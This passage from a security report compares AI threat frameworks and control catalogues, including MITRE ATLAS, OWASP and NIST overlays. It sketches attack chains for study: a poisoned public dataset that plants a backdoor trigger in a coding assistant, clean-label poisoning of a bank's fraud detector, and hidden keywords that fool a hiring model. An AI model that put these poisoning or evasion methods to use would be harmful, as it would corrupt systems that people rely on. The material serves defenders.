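Attacker knowledge matters most when a company wants to find out whether a defence works. Suppose a tester takes an image *x* and finds a small change *δ* that makes the model *f* give a wrong answer *t*:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

The tester then adds a defence *d*, which cleans up each image before it reaches the model, and feeds in the same altered images. If the model now answers correctly, the defence seems to work. But an attacker who knows about the defence will look for a change that survives the cleaning:

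*f*(*d*(*x* + *δ*)) = *t*

Specialists call an attack adaptive if it is designed around a particular defence. Searching for such an attack is different from the first test, which provides little evidence about whether that search will succeed.

Many published defences have failed for this reason. Some appeared strong because they disrupted gradients, the calculations an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Researchers broke several by replacing the step that blocked the calculation with an approximation. Vassilev and colleagues also report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed 13 defences with adaptive attacks.

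Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it and try them on the real target. This can work because different models often make the same mistakes. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection in roughly this way. Other black-box methods attack the target directly, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

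Actual attackers are often much less sophisticated than this. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a commercial detector of phishing pages marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers identified 100 of them as evasion attempts. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A defence that fails an adaptive test might still have stopped all 100 attempts.

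Both tests are useful, but they support different claims. A company can use a test with known attacks to show that its phishing filter copes with what criminals currently send. It needs the adaptive test if it claims to resist a state, or expects criminals to keep trying until something works. If a framework requires "testing against evasion" without stating what the attacker knows, a company can test only with known attacks and still claim to resist such attackers.

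### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS (2026) organizes attacks by the steps of an intrusion. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as gaining access, and a technique is a way to achieve it. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's general list. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model.

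Suppose an attacker wants a company's coding assistant to suggest insecure code. The attack might use these entries:

1. The attacker reads the engineers' blog posts to find out which public dataset they use (AML.T0000.002, Technical Blogs).
2. The attacker publishes an altered copy of that dataset (AML.T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets).
3. The company downloads the copy and trains on it (AML.T0010.002, Data, a form of supply chain compromise).
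4. Someone later gives the assistant an input that contains the trigger (Insert Backdoor Trigger).

This layout shows several points where the company could interfere with the attack. It could disclose less about its data publicly, check where a dataset came from, or examine the assistant's suggestions before anyone uses them. NIST's taxonomy better explains why the poisoned data would work, but it includes much less on how the attacker would find the right dataset.

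ATLAS has grown quickly. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports about 101 techniques by May 2026, or roughly 170 entries with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a security training body, counts 35 mitigations and 57 case studies in a version of about the same size. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases a new version monthly, so a framework that cites ATLAS should name the release.

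Links to other lists can go out of date just as fast. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), but the July release of ATLAS still uses the old name. In October, MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, which makes its boundary with ATLAS less clear.

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity label. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. The labels help a company separate laboratory results from incidents, but they reflect the evidence MITRE has rather than how difficult a technique is. For example, MITRE labels the use of journals and conference proceedings to learn about a target only "feasible". Anybody can read a published paper, but an attacker who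 does so leaves very little evidence.

Similarly, the number of case studies that mention an attack is not a reliable measure of how common it is. The case studies include researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks. MITRE also relies partly on outside submissions, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP's lists are short enough for a developer to read in one sitting. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications lists prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fourth. It also includes weaknesses that can cause harm without an attacker, such as misinformation. Excessive agency covers models with more tools or permissions than their task requires. A typical entry has a description, common examples, ways to prevent the problem and a few attack scenarios.

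A separate top ten for agentic applications, published in December 2025, covers systems that act through tools. Its first entry is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal. The list also includes tool misuse, memory poisoning, and rogue agents.

Because the list is limited to ten entries, some important threats don't get their own. The 2023 list for language models had an entry for model theft. The 2025 edition instead mentions model extraction under "unbounded consumption", an entry mainly about excessive use of a model's computing resources. That may suit the many developers who build on somebody else's model and have no weights to lose, but the top ten would be a poor threat list for a company that trains frontier models.

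### Data poisoning in all three

A company that looks up data poisoning will find the following:

| | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS | OWASP list for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main entry | NISTAML.013, with separate identifiers for clean-label, targeted and backdoor poisoning | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data | LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning |
| Access required | Control of some training data, with or without its labels | A compromised supplier, or earlier access to the system | Examples for different stages of training |
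| Evidence of real use | Three past incidents | A maturity label and case studies | Illustrative scenarios and links to outside reports |
| Cost to the attacker | No figure | No field | No figure |
| Likelihood | None | No field | None, beyond a place in the top ten |
| Defences | Discussion of methods and their weaknesses | Named mitigations | List of preventive measures |

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues gives the most detail on the access poisoning requires, but its chapters give different impressions of how hard the attack is. In the chapter on predictive AI, they call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over training. In the chapter on generative AI, they say it may be practical, largely because developers of large models collect text and images from all over the internet. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker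 may be able to buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents. Vassilev and colleagues say that someone with limited money could do this, but they don't estimate the price.

The amount of poisoned data can also be tiny. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, cites a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which replacing 0.001 per cent of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. None of the three lists has a standard place to record such a figure, though having one would help a company decide how carefully to screen its data.

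PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists Poison Training Data as "realized", meaning that it has been used in practice. Three incidents in the NIST report support that label. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. But all three systems kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them after release, so the incidents are weak evidence about the risk to a company that trains a model once on data it has checked.

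The narrower ATLAS entry for publishing a poisoned dataset has a lower rating of "demonstrated", according to PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*. A company worried about public datasets would therefore get the wrong impression if it read only the general entry. A July memo from INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, blurs this distinction. It groups the 2023 Wikipedia and LAION cases with Tay as prominent real-world poisoning, although in the 2023 work researchers were demonstrating what an attacker could do.

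Shared names also help companies distinguish data poisoning from malware in model files. Vectra AI says data poisoning is no longer theoretical, and part of its evidence is malware that researchers found in a popular model repository in May 2026. Such malware is serious, but an attacker can plant it without altering any training data, and a scan for malicious code won't find poisoned training examples. A company that calls both attacks "poisoning" may buy a malware scanner and wrongly believe it has protected its training data.

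### Choosing which attacks matter

A company can use any of these lists to check for omissions. For example, a developer who compared the RAND security levels with the NIST index would see that RAND leaves out data poisoning and that the NIST index has no entry for bribing an employee.

However, no list of these attacks is complete. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024 and did not try to cover them all. A company should also look for attacks that depend on its own arrangements, such as an outside labelling service that few people remember it uses.

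Listing attacks is separate from deciding which ones to spend money on. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out how organisations should make decisions in light of the attacks they describe. Others have tried to guide those decisions with scores. PromptRiskDB gives Poison Training Data a "priority score" of 108 and Publish Poisoned Datasets 89, though the ATLAS entries have no field for such scores. A score that is the same for every reader cannot reflect who is able to change a particular company's training data.

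Two organizations can face different risks from data poisoning but find the same entry for it, with the same identifier and maturity label. For a bank that retrains its fraud detector every night on the day's transactions, poisoning belongs near the top of the list. Any customer can add to the training data by making a payment, so a patient criminal could try to teach the detector that a certain pattern is normal. A law firm that rents a chatbot and never trains anything can do little about poisoning except question its supplier, and should worry more about instructions hidden in the documents it asks the chatbot to read.

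## Connecting each threat to a control in writing

Suppose the security team at the bank that retrains its fraud detector every night proposes to deal with data poisoning by logging and reviewing every change to the training data. This wouldn't stop a criminal who poisons the data by making ordinary payments, because each payment is a genuine record and a reviewer would have no reason to reject it.

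A team that has to write a rationale explaining why the control addresses the threat must consider this question before the bank spends any money. Many frameworks contain only a mapping, a table that pairs threats with controls. A mapping shows that somebody considered the two related, but it often doesn't explain how the control works or what could defeat it.

### The Common Criteria

The strictest rules for rationales predate today's AI systems and come from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as payment terminals and electronic passports. A manufacturer writes a security target, which sets out what its product protects against and how, and an independent laboratory checks the product against it. A protection profile sets out the same things for a whole type of product, so that competing manufacturers can work to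 one set of requirements.

Under the current Common Criteria (2022), the author of either document starts by defining a security problem, using these elements:

- Threats, each an adverse action by some agent against an asset. One example is a paid hacker with substantial expertise who copies confidential files over a network.
- Policies, which are rules an organisation imposes, such as a national standard for passwords.
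- Assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that its users have enough training or that nobody will connect it to an untrusted network.

The author then writes objectives in ordinary language, some for the product and some for its surroundings. The author turns the product's objectives into requirements, using standard components from a catalogue so that evaluators know exactly what to check. The objectives for the surroundings stay in ordinary language because the laboratory does not evaluate the surroundings.

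A rationale normally connects the problem to the objectives, and another connects the product's objectives to the requirements. Each has a tracing and a justification. In the first, the tracing shows which objective addresses which threat, policy or assumption. Every threat needs at least one objective, and every objective must trace back to a threat, policy or assumption, which prevents the addition of features that serve no purpose. The justification is an argument that the threat would be countered if the product and its surroundings achieved those objectives.

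In the standard's example, the threat (T17) is that someone reads confidential information in transit between A and B. The objective (OT12) is that the product keeps information in transit between them confidential, and the justification is "T17 is directly countered by OT12". One line is enough because the objective is to prevent exactly what the threat describes, but most AI threats need a longer argument.

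The word "counter" is also broader than a reader might expect, since it covers removing a threat, making the attack harder, and reducing its effects with backups or insurance. A bank that insured itself against fraud losses could therefore claim to have countered data poisoning, even though its fraud detector would be as easy to poison as before.

The method is also only as good as the problem the author starts with. The Common Criteria take that problem as given and don't cover how to derive it. Evaluators accept the assumptions without testing them, although they may catch one that is unrealistic for the type of product. The author can't assume anything about the product's own behaviour, but can leave an awkward threat to the product's environment by assuming that someone else will deal with it. That assumption is at least written down, so a customer can find it.

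ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2025), the final draft of a fifth edition, retains the clauses on tracing and justification. According to its introduction, unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

### A certified rationale for AI software

Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2022) applies this method to a software library for building and running neural networks. The only threat it lists is evasion with images that look unaltered to a person. Huawei also assumes that developers who use the library train their models on a trusted dataset, which puts data poisoning out of scope. The bank could not make this assumption, because its training data comes from its customers.

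Huawei's objective for countering the threat is "high image classification accuracy" under attack. The Common Criteria catalogue had no suitable component, so Huawei wrote a new class of requirements for AI, with blanks for the defence, the kinds of network, the conditions of use and the accuracy the model must keep. The coverage rationale in every row is "Direct coverage".

The figures in the requirements are more informative. The three tests below all use standard research images:

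| Network and images | Attack | Accuracy on unaltered images, before defence | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, with defence | Pass mark under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | Five steps | 98.7% | 11.5% | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| ResNet50, small photographs | One step | 94.9% | 16.0% | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| ResNet50, small photographs | Five steps | 94.9% | 0% | 43.6% | 34.8% |

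Each pass mark is 80 per cent of the accuracy that Huawei itself reported for the defended model. In the hardest test, a model can misclassify nearly two thirds of the altered photographs and still meet the requirement. Getting just over a third right is much better than getting none right, but few people would call it high accuracy. The defence also reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 94.9 to 83.5 per cent in that test. The phrase "Direct coverage" doesn't indicate either the pass marks or this loss of accuracy.

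The product passed its evaluation in April 2024. In *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9*, Brown (2024) reports that the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests and then spent six weeks on their own attacks, using altered images from other AI software. They found no exploitable vulnerabilities and no threats that the product failed to counter. But the evaluation excluded applications that train a model on a dataset and ordinary use of a trained model. A customer who read only the findings could wrongly conclude that the certificate covers poisoned data. Brown advises customers to check that their own environment is consistent with the security target.

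Huawei did not claim conformance to any protection profile, so it could choose its own threats. A profile for AI would limit that choice. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk scheduled for October, describes a modular profile for machine learning systems in general. The profile's AI assets come from a draft European standard, prEN 18282, and under the proposal evaluators would use traditional penetration testing aimed at those assets.

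### The draft European standard

The draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports the cybersecurity requirements that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk AI systems. It applies to providers of many kinds of system, so they have to work out their own security problem. The headings in its table of contents show the order of the work:

| Clause | Headings | What a provider has to settle |
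|---|---|---|
| 5. Framework | Relationship between threats, vulnerabilities and measures; required outcomes; documentation | How the parts fit together |
| 6. Circumstances | Scope and operational context; assets; operating and deployment circumstances | What it is protecting, and where the system runs |
| 7. Vulnerabilities | Identification process; scope; link to threats and measures | Where the system is weak |
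| 8. Threats | Identification process; scope; link to vulnerabilities and measures | Who or what could exploit those weaknesses |
| 9. Risks | Relevance; risk acceptance and links to risk control measures | Which risks need action and which it can accept |
| 10. Measures | Data poisoning; model poisoning; evasion; confidentiality attacks; model flaws; generative AI | What to do about each |

Going by these headings, a provider should be able to trace a vulnerability to a threat and then to a measure, and back again, similar to the tracing in the Common Criteria. The annex listing AI-specific assets is part of the requirements, while the annex with examples of threats and measures is only guidance.

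The draft's principles contain one clear duty to give reasons. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative but must justify that choice in the system's technical documentation. The principle doesn't require a provider to justify using the expected technique, although that technique could also fail in unusual circumstances.

CEN-CENELEC also promise objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. These would take the standard well beyond a mapping of threats to controls. They will be hard to write because, as the same draft acknowledges, a measure's effectiveness depends on the data, the model's architecture, the system's scale and the setting. For example, a limit that protects a hospital's image classifier may be ineffective at a bank.

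For each of the first five attack types in clause 10, the draft's contents list has the headings prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft uses "measure" as the general term and "control" only for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time. A company that also uses SP 800-53 would call the measures under all five headings "controls".

The split helps a provider notice when it has put all its effort into prevention. For example, a company that checks its incoming data carefully may have nothing to write under "resolve". It then has no plan for a model that has already learned from poisoned data, and deleting the records won't fix that model. Generative AI has a single heading without this split, which starts on page 35, and the next clause, on testing, starts on page 36.

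Two boundaries in the draft could leave gaps in a rationale. The scope describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset, but the definition also includes data that a system retrieves while in use. A company whose chatbot looks up documents should cover both, since an attacker can plant a false document among them without touching the training data. The draft's scope also excludes conventional cybersecurity. If a thief uses a stolen password to alter training records, the provider needs a second standard to cover the password theft, and someone has to check that the two sets of measures leave no gap between them.

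### SAFE-AI and RAND's tool

Kressel and colleagues join the two kinds of security in one table. Their SAFE-AI guide starts with attacks, many of them from ATLAS, and connects them to controls in SP 800-53. They divide a system into four elements:

- The environment, meaning infrastructure, networks, computing and storage.
- The AI platform, which includes the operating system and other software.
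- The AI model.
- The AI data, used for training and tuning.

The division matters because the same control can require different work in different places. For example, least privilege limits who can log in to the server when it is applied to the environment, and who can change a training record when it is applied to AI data. An assessor who checked only the logins might miss a contractor with permission to relabel thousands of training examples.

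SAFE-AI requires each risk to be addressed in at least one element. This is a weak requirement for data poisoning, which can enter through several elements. However, Kressel and colleagues include residual risk and do not claim to have answered every attack. They point out that most organisations will acquire large language models from others, with little or no way to determine the risks of running them. If the only control for a poisoned model is to inspect it before purchase, many buyers would have to record most of that risk as residual.

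The guide adds to only the prepare, select and assess steps of NIST's seven-step process for managing risk in federal systems, so an agency could adopt it without redoing its paperwork. This is a practical advantage over a full Common Criteria rationale.

RAND's online AI security tool gives a short reason for each control, under the heading "Why the Control Is Relevant". Each row also names the threats the control mitigates, using lists from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). In the tool's table for AI in internal products, the control most relevant to the bank is to document and review all changes to training datasets, model code and configurations. According to RAND, this prevents unauthorised or malicious modifications, and so protects against data poisoning, supply chain vulnerabilities and model theft.

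This partly describes a mechanism, in which a reviewer sees a bad change and rejects it. This check works only if the change looks bad to the reviewer, an assumption RAND does not state.

The pairings also differ between RAND's tables. The table for external products words this control identically but lists model poisoning instead of model theft among its threats. RAND doesn't explain the difference, and it is hard to see why reviewing changes would hinder model theft in one kind of product and not the other. The internal table lists 19 threats for another control, regular monitoring and auditing of interactions with the model. Monitoring is probably relevant to all 19, but the row doesn't show which ones it would usually catch.

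Anyone who copies these rows into a risk register should also check the OWASP numbers. RAND lists training data poisoning as LLM03 and model theft as LLM10, which matches OWASP's 2023 list but not its 2025 list.

### Scoring frameworks against lists of attacks

Some researchers have tried to measure how much of the threat landscape each framework covers. The need for this was clear by 2023, when *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) compared frameworks organised by security activity with those organised by threat. It found that activity-based frameworks protect against unknown as well as known risks, but that it is hard to evaluate which threats they cover. Threat-based frameworks help defenders prepare for particular attackers but leave out accidents.

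In the largest scoring exercise, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) assessed 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The threats fall into nine categories, such as memory poisoning and data leakage. They used a three-point scale and expected a framework to average at least 2. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism, which averaged 1.231 across all the frameworks, followed by data leakage at 1.340. OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3 per cent. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

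These numbers look more exact than the method allows. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidate threats from a technical description of agent systems, and one professional with an NVIDIA certification did the initial expert review. The researchers also told the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single models, including those in NIST's publications. This kept the list focused on risks new to groups of agents. But it also gave NIST's documents little credit for the attacks they cover best, so their scores are a poor guide for a company that runs one ordinary model.

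The leading framework's 65.3 per cent may also be an average score divided by the maximum of 3, rather than the proportion it covered. That would explain how it could score 65.3 per cent when Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category. The average score would be 1.96, just under the expected 2. On that reading, if the lowest possible score is 1, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33 per cent.

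Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, started from security goals instead of attacks. They compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, clause by clause, with six goals for models that customers rent through the cloud. One goal, service integrity, means that customers get the model they contracted for and an accurate bill. For the first half, they require the following for every input *x* in the customer's workload:

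*D*(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *M\** is the model in the contract, *S* is whatever actually answers the request, and *D* measures the difference between their outputs, which must not exceed a small limit, *ε*. A provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model would normally break this condition. None of the seven groups covers service integrity from the customer's side.

That finding is more useful than a percentage because a standards body can read the definition and decide whether to add a requirement. The researchers chose the goals themselves, so another team might find different gaps. A second person independently coded 30 of the 120 research studies in their survey, with agreement between 0.71 and 0.94 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect), but this check did not cover the comparison with frameworks.

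A broad framework may also do little with each attack it covers. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares existing approaches on eight dimensions, including whether they assess different attack techniques independently. It describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the British government's machine learning principles as valuable for setting expectations but primarily normative. Both can mention a wide range of risks without helping a company decide whether its defence against a particular one is effective.

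### A full chain for data poisoning

The bank can do better than a score by writing out the whole argument for its detector. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day and trains the detector on any payment that nobody disputes within 60 days, labeling it legitimate. A criminal group opens 200 accounts and uses them for several months to make transfers in an unusual pattern, such as two quick payments to a new recipient at three in the morning. Nobody disputes the transfers, so the detector learns to treat the pattern as normal. The group then breaks into other customers' accounts and steals from them using the same pattern.

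This is a form of clean-label poisoning. Every record is true and correctly labeled "legitimate", so the bank can't find the poison by checking records one at a time. The table uses the Common Criteria's order for the argument and the European draft's five headings for the measures, but the measures and figures are invented for the example.

| Link | What the bank writes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
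| Asset | The detector's ability to recognise fraud | The bank also relies on another model that it has forgotten to list |
| Threat | A group with 200 accounts teaches the detector to accept a fraudulent pattern | The group has thousands of accounts |
| Assumption | Outsiders can change the training data only by making payments | A stolen staff password lets someone edit records directly |
| Objective | 200 accounts cannot make the detector miss fraud it would otherwise catch | The bank never measures this |
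| Prevent | Train on no more than five payments per account per day | The group opens more accounts |
| Detect | Run the new model and a six-month-old one on the same payments, and investigate where they disagree | The group works slowly enough to influence both models |
| Respond | Keep the old model in service and freeze suspicious accounts | Nobody has authority to do this at night |
| Resolve | Remove the group's payments and retrain | The bank fails to identify some of the accounts |
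| Control | Block transfers to new recipients above £500 per account per day, whatever the detector's result | The group steals smaller amounts from more people |
| Residual risk | Thefts below the limit until customers notice | Customers take longer to notice than expected |

The table is mostly tracing, so the bank still has to justify the claim that these measures achieve the objective. With the limit of five payments, 200 accounts can contribute at most 1,000 records a day, or 0.1 per cent of the total. That is a hundred times the share of medical misinformation that made language models less reliable in the *Nature Medicine* study. The study shows that the bank can't call a share safe just because it is small, though it doesn't show that the bank's limit will fail, because a fraud detector is a very different model.

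The bank needs to run its own experiment. It could add simulated payments to a copy of the training data at a rate of 0.1 per cent, retrain the detector and measure how much more fraud gets through. If the detector still catches nearly all fraud, the result supports the justification. If not, the bank can lower the limit and test again.

The residual risk can have a figure as well. If the group breaks into 100 accounts, steals £500 a day from each and goes unnoticed for three days, customers lose £150,000. The bank's managers can use that figure to decide whether to accept the risk, insure against it or reduce the daily limit, which they couldn't do if the threat were only marked "mitigated" in the mapping.

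The assumption about outsiders matters as much as any of the measures. Someone with a stolen password could add a million records in one night, and the limit on payments per account would not apply. The bank therefore depends on ordinary controls, including least privilege for everyone who can write to the training data. These controls belong in the same rationale, even if a different team manages them.

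### Why a mapping cannot show that the controls are enough

RAND's control, reviewing all changes to the training data, could work well against an employee who secretly relabels a thousand fraudulent payments as legitimate. It would do almost nothing against the group with 200 accounts. Both attacks are data poisoning, so the control gets the same tick for both in a mapping. A more detailed list of attacks would separate some of these cases, but not all.

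Adding more controls to the row doesn't necessarily solve this, because one event can defeat several of them. Ee and colleagues describe an accident in 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent the explosion.

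The bank's measures have a similar weakness, because the limit on payments per account and the plan to remove the group's payments both depend on knowing who is behind each account. If the bank's identity checks are poor, both measures fail. The £500 limit doesn't depend on those checks, so it matters more than its single row in the table suggests.

A control can also be relevant to a threat but unavailable to the person who faces it. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, some use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from a dishonest or curious provider. A customer can't adopt any of these without the provider's cooperation, so a framework that correctly pairs the threat with such a defence doesn't make the customer any safer.

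Mapping threats to controls is still an easy way to find omissions. If a threat has no control, the company either has a gap or needs to explain why the threat doesn't apply. A listed control is weak evidence of protection, since it shows only that somebody thought about the threat. It makes sense to map every threat but write full rationales only for the few that could do serious damage.

Rationales can be just as empty, as Huawei's two-word entries suggest. A rationale is worth the effort when it is specific enough for someone to prove wrong. For example, one of the bank's engineers could check the claim "Outsiders can change the training data only by making payments" in an afternoon by looking up who has permission to write to the database.

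## Adapting an existing control catalogue to AI

The bank that wrote a rationale for its fraud detector already had most of the controls in it. Like any bank, it limited who could edit important records, and its auditors knew how to check those limits. Most publishers of AI security frameworks also build on existing controls.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 through its overlays. The Cloud Security Alliance has written a separate catalogue for AI, based on its older one for cloud services. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish requirements for how an organisation manages security or AI, and list controls in annexes.

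### NIST's overlay project

The project now called COSIS began in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), after people at an earlier workshop had asked for more practical help. NIST announced the project in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, promising "implementation-focused guidelines". That September, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) wrote in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* that existing guidelines were often very high-level and that organisations needed some that assessors could apply consistently.

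The format is not new. In slides for a workshop in January, NIST (2026) cited existing overlays for industrial equipment, high-performance computing, national security systems and especially valuable government assets. The AI series has five use cases in four volumes, because the two on agents share one, plus a volume on method:

| Volume | Subject | What it covers | Latest public text |
|---|---|---|---|
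| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and methodology | The approach behind every overlay | Outline, January 2026 |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Systems that forecast or classify, such as those that screen job applicants | Outline with 11 worked controls, January 2026 |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Systems that create text, images or other content | Concept paper, August 2025 |
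| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Links between SP 800-53 and NIST's guidance on secure development and misuse | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents | Single agents, and several agents working together | Concept paper, August 2025 |

NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first two volumes to the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June. It missed both dates. In early December, the January outline was still the newest item on NIST's project page. NIST had planned in January to finish the whole series in 2027, if resources allowed.

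### The method in the January outline

The outline shows how NIST gets from a list of attacks to a set of controls. One of its two examples is a company that uses predictive AI to scan job applications, predict which candidates will succeed and automate the first round of screening. The company updates the model after interviews and hires. Suppose some applicants hide keywords in white text, which a recruiter can't see but the model can read. NIST's method would treat the problem roughly like this:

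1. Describe the use, including who hosts the model and whether its data is proprietary or comes from the public.
2. Look up the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy. The hidden keywords are a form of evasion, NISTAML.022.
3. Find controls in SP 800-53 that could help against those attacks.
4. Mark the controls that the organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline.
5. Tailor the selected controls to the use.

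In the last step, NIST can change a control's requirement, recommend values for its blanks, add to its discussion, or suggest related controls and further reading. Each organisation then decides whether to refine the result for its own system.

Pillitteri and Vassilev add a comparison with the controls an organisation already has. In their example, the risk is model poisoning, and the possible controls include least privilege, system monitoring and software integrity checks. They point out that an organisation may not apply every control to every part of a system. For example, a company might check its servers' software for tampering every night but never check the model file stored on the same machine. The company would have an integrity control, but an attacker could still replace the model without triggering an alert.

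The starting assumptions changed between these two versions. In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev assumed that an organisation had a security programme and had chosen controls to manage its risks. By January, NIST also assumed that the AI system was moderate-impact and that the organisation had implemented the whole moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short because NIST doesn't have to repeat hundreds of pages of ordinary security controls. But a company outside government may never have used the baseline, in which case the overlay would add to a set of controls the company hasn't implemented. NIST asked for alternatives and said it intended to revisit the assumption.

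### Least privilege in the overlay

NIST does not change the AC-6 requirement but adds a paragraph of discussion. It advises organisations to give users, services, models and pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train a model) only the access they need. It also suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it. Each account should have access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

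This is good advice for the hiring company. The screening service needs to read new applications and run the model, but it doesn't need to edit the records of past hires used to train the model. If the company runs everything under one shared account, an intruder who takes over the service can use that account to poison the training data. Giving the service its own restricted account removes that access.

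However, assessors judge a system against the requirement, and the paragraph is only discussion text. A company with one shared account could argue that the account needs all its access because it is used for all the work. An assessor might well disagree, but the tailored requirement would not settle the argument.

NIST also expects people and software to need different access at different stages of the model's life. That is a reason to review permissions often, but the outline does not fill in the review frequency that AC-6(7) leaves blank. The outline also does not include AC-6(8), the enhancement that stops software from running at higher privilege than its user, among its worked controls or those it proposes to add. This omission matters less for predictive AI than for an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, so NIST may still include the enhancement in a later volume.

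### Vulnerability scanning in the overlay

RA-5 requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities, fix what it finds within a set time and share the results with the right people. It leaves the organisation to fill in how often to scan, and this is the only blank in the outline's worked controls for which NIST recommends a value. NIST recommends scanning when the organisation deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment".

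The last part replaces one blank with another. Even the second part can be read in two ways. The bank that retrains its fraud detector every night would have to scan 365 times a year if each new model counts as a significant change, but could choose to scan once a year if none does. NIST could have narrowed the choice by setting a maximum interval or saying whether routine retraining counts.

The discussion is more useful on what to scan. Organisations should consider how to extend their existing tools to machine learning frameworks, model files and specialised libraries that change often. A company that scans only its operating systems would miss a known flaw in the library that loads its models.

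The outline pairs RA-5 with targeted poisoning and model poisoning. A vulnerability scanner can find a flaw that would let an intruder reach the training records, but like a malware scanner, it won't detect poisoned records. NIST doesn't state this connection.

### What the eleven worked controls change

NIST added discussion to all eleven controls it worked through and recommended a parameter value for one, RA-5. It did not change any control's requirements.

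| Control | In moderate baseline | Attacks the outline lists | Main addition to the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Model and data poisoning | Separate, restricted accounts for services and pipelines |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Targeted and model poisoning | Record AI software, data pipelines and model settings |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Evasion | Check how small changes affect the model's behaviour |
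| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Targeted and model poisoning | Extend scans to AI components |
| SA-11(2), threat modelling by developers | No | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks | Track weaknesses in models, datasets and tools |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | Evasion | Include resilience against known attacks |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat information | No | Evasion | Apply lessons from earlier deployments |
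| SC-5(3), monitoring for denial of service | No | Model extraction | Watch for unusual activity and runaway model updates |
| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Privacy attacks | Test whether attackers can extract information |
| SI-3(8), detection of unauthorised commands | No | Model poisoning | Check incoming data for system commands |
| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Yes | Model extraction | Monitor use of datasets, algorithms and models |

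The overlay would be stronger in practice than the count suggests. Six of the eleven controls are outside the moderate baseline, so a company that adopted the overlay would take on six requirements that, although not newly written, might be new to it. For the other five, the overlay mainly adds guidance on applying controls the company should already be following.

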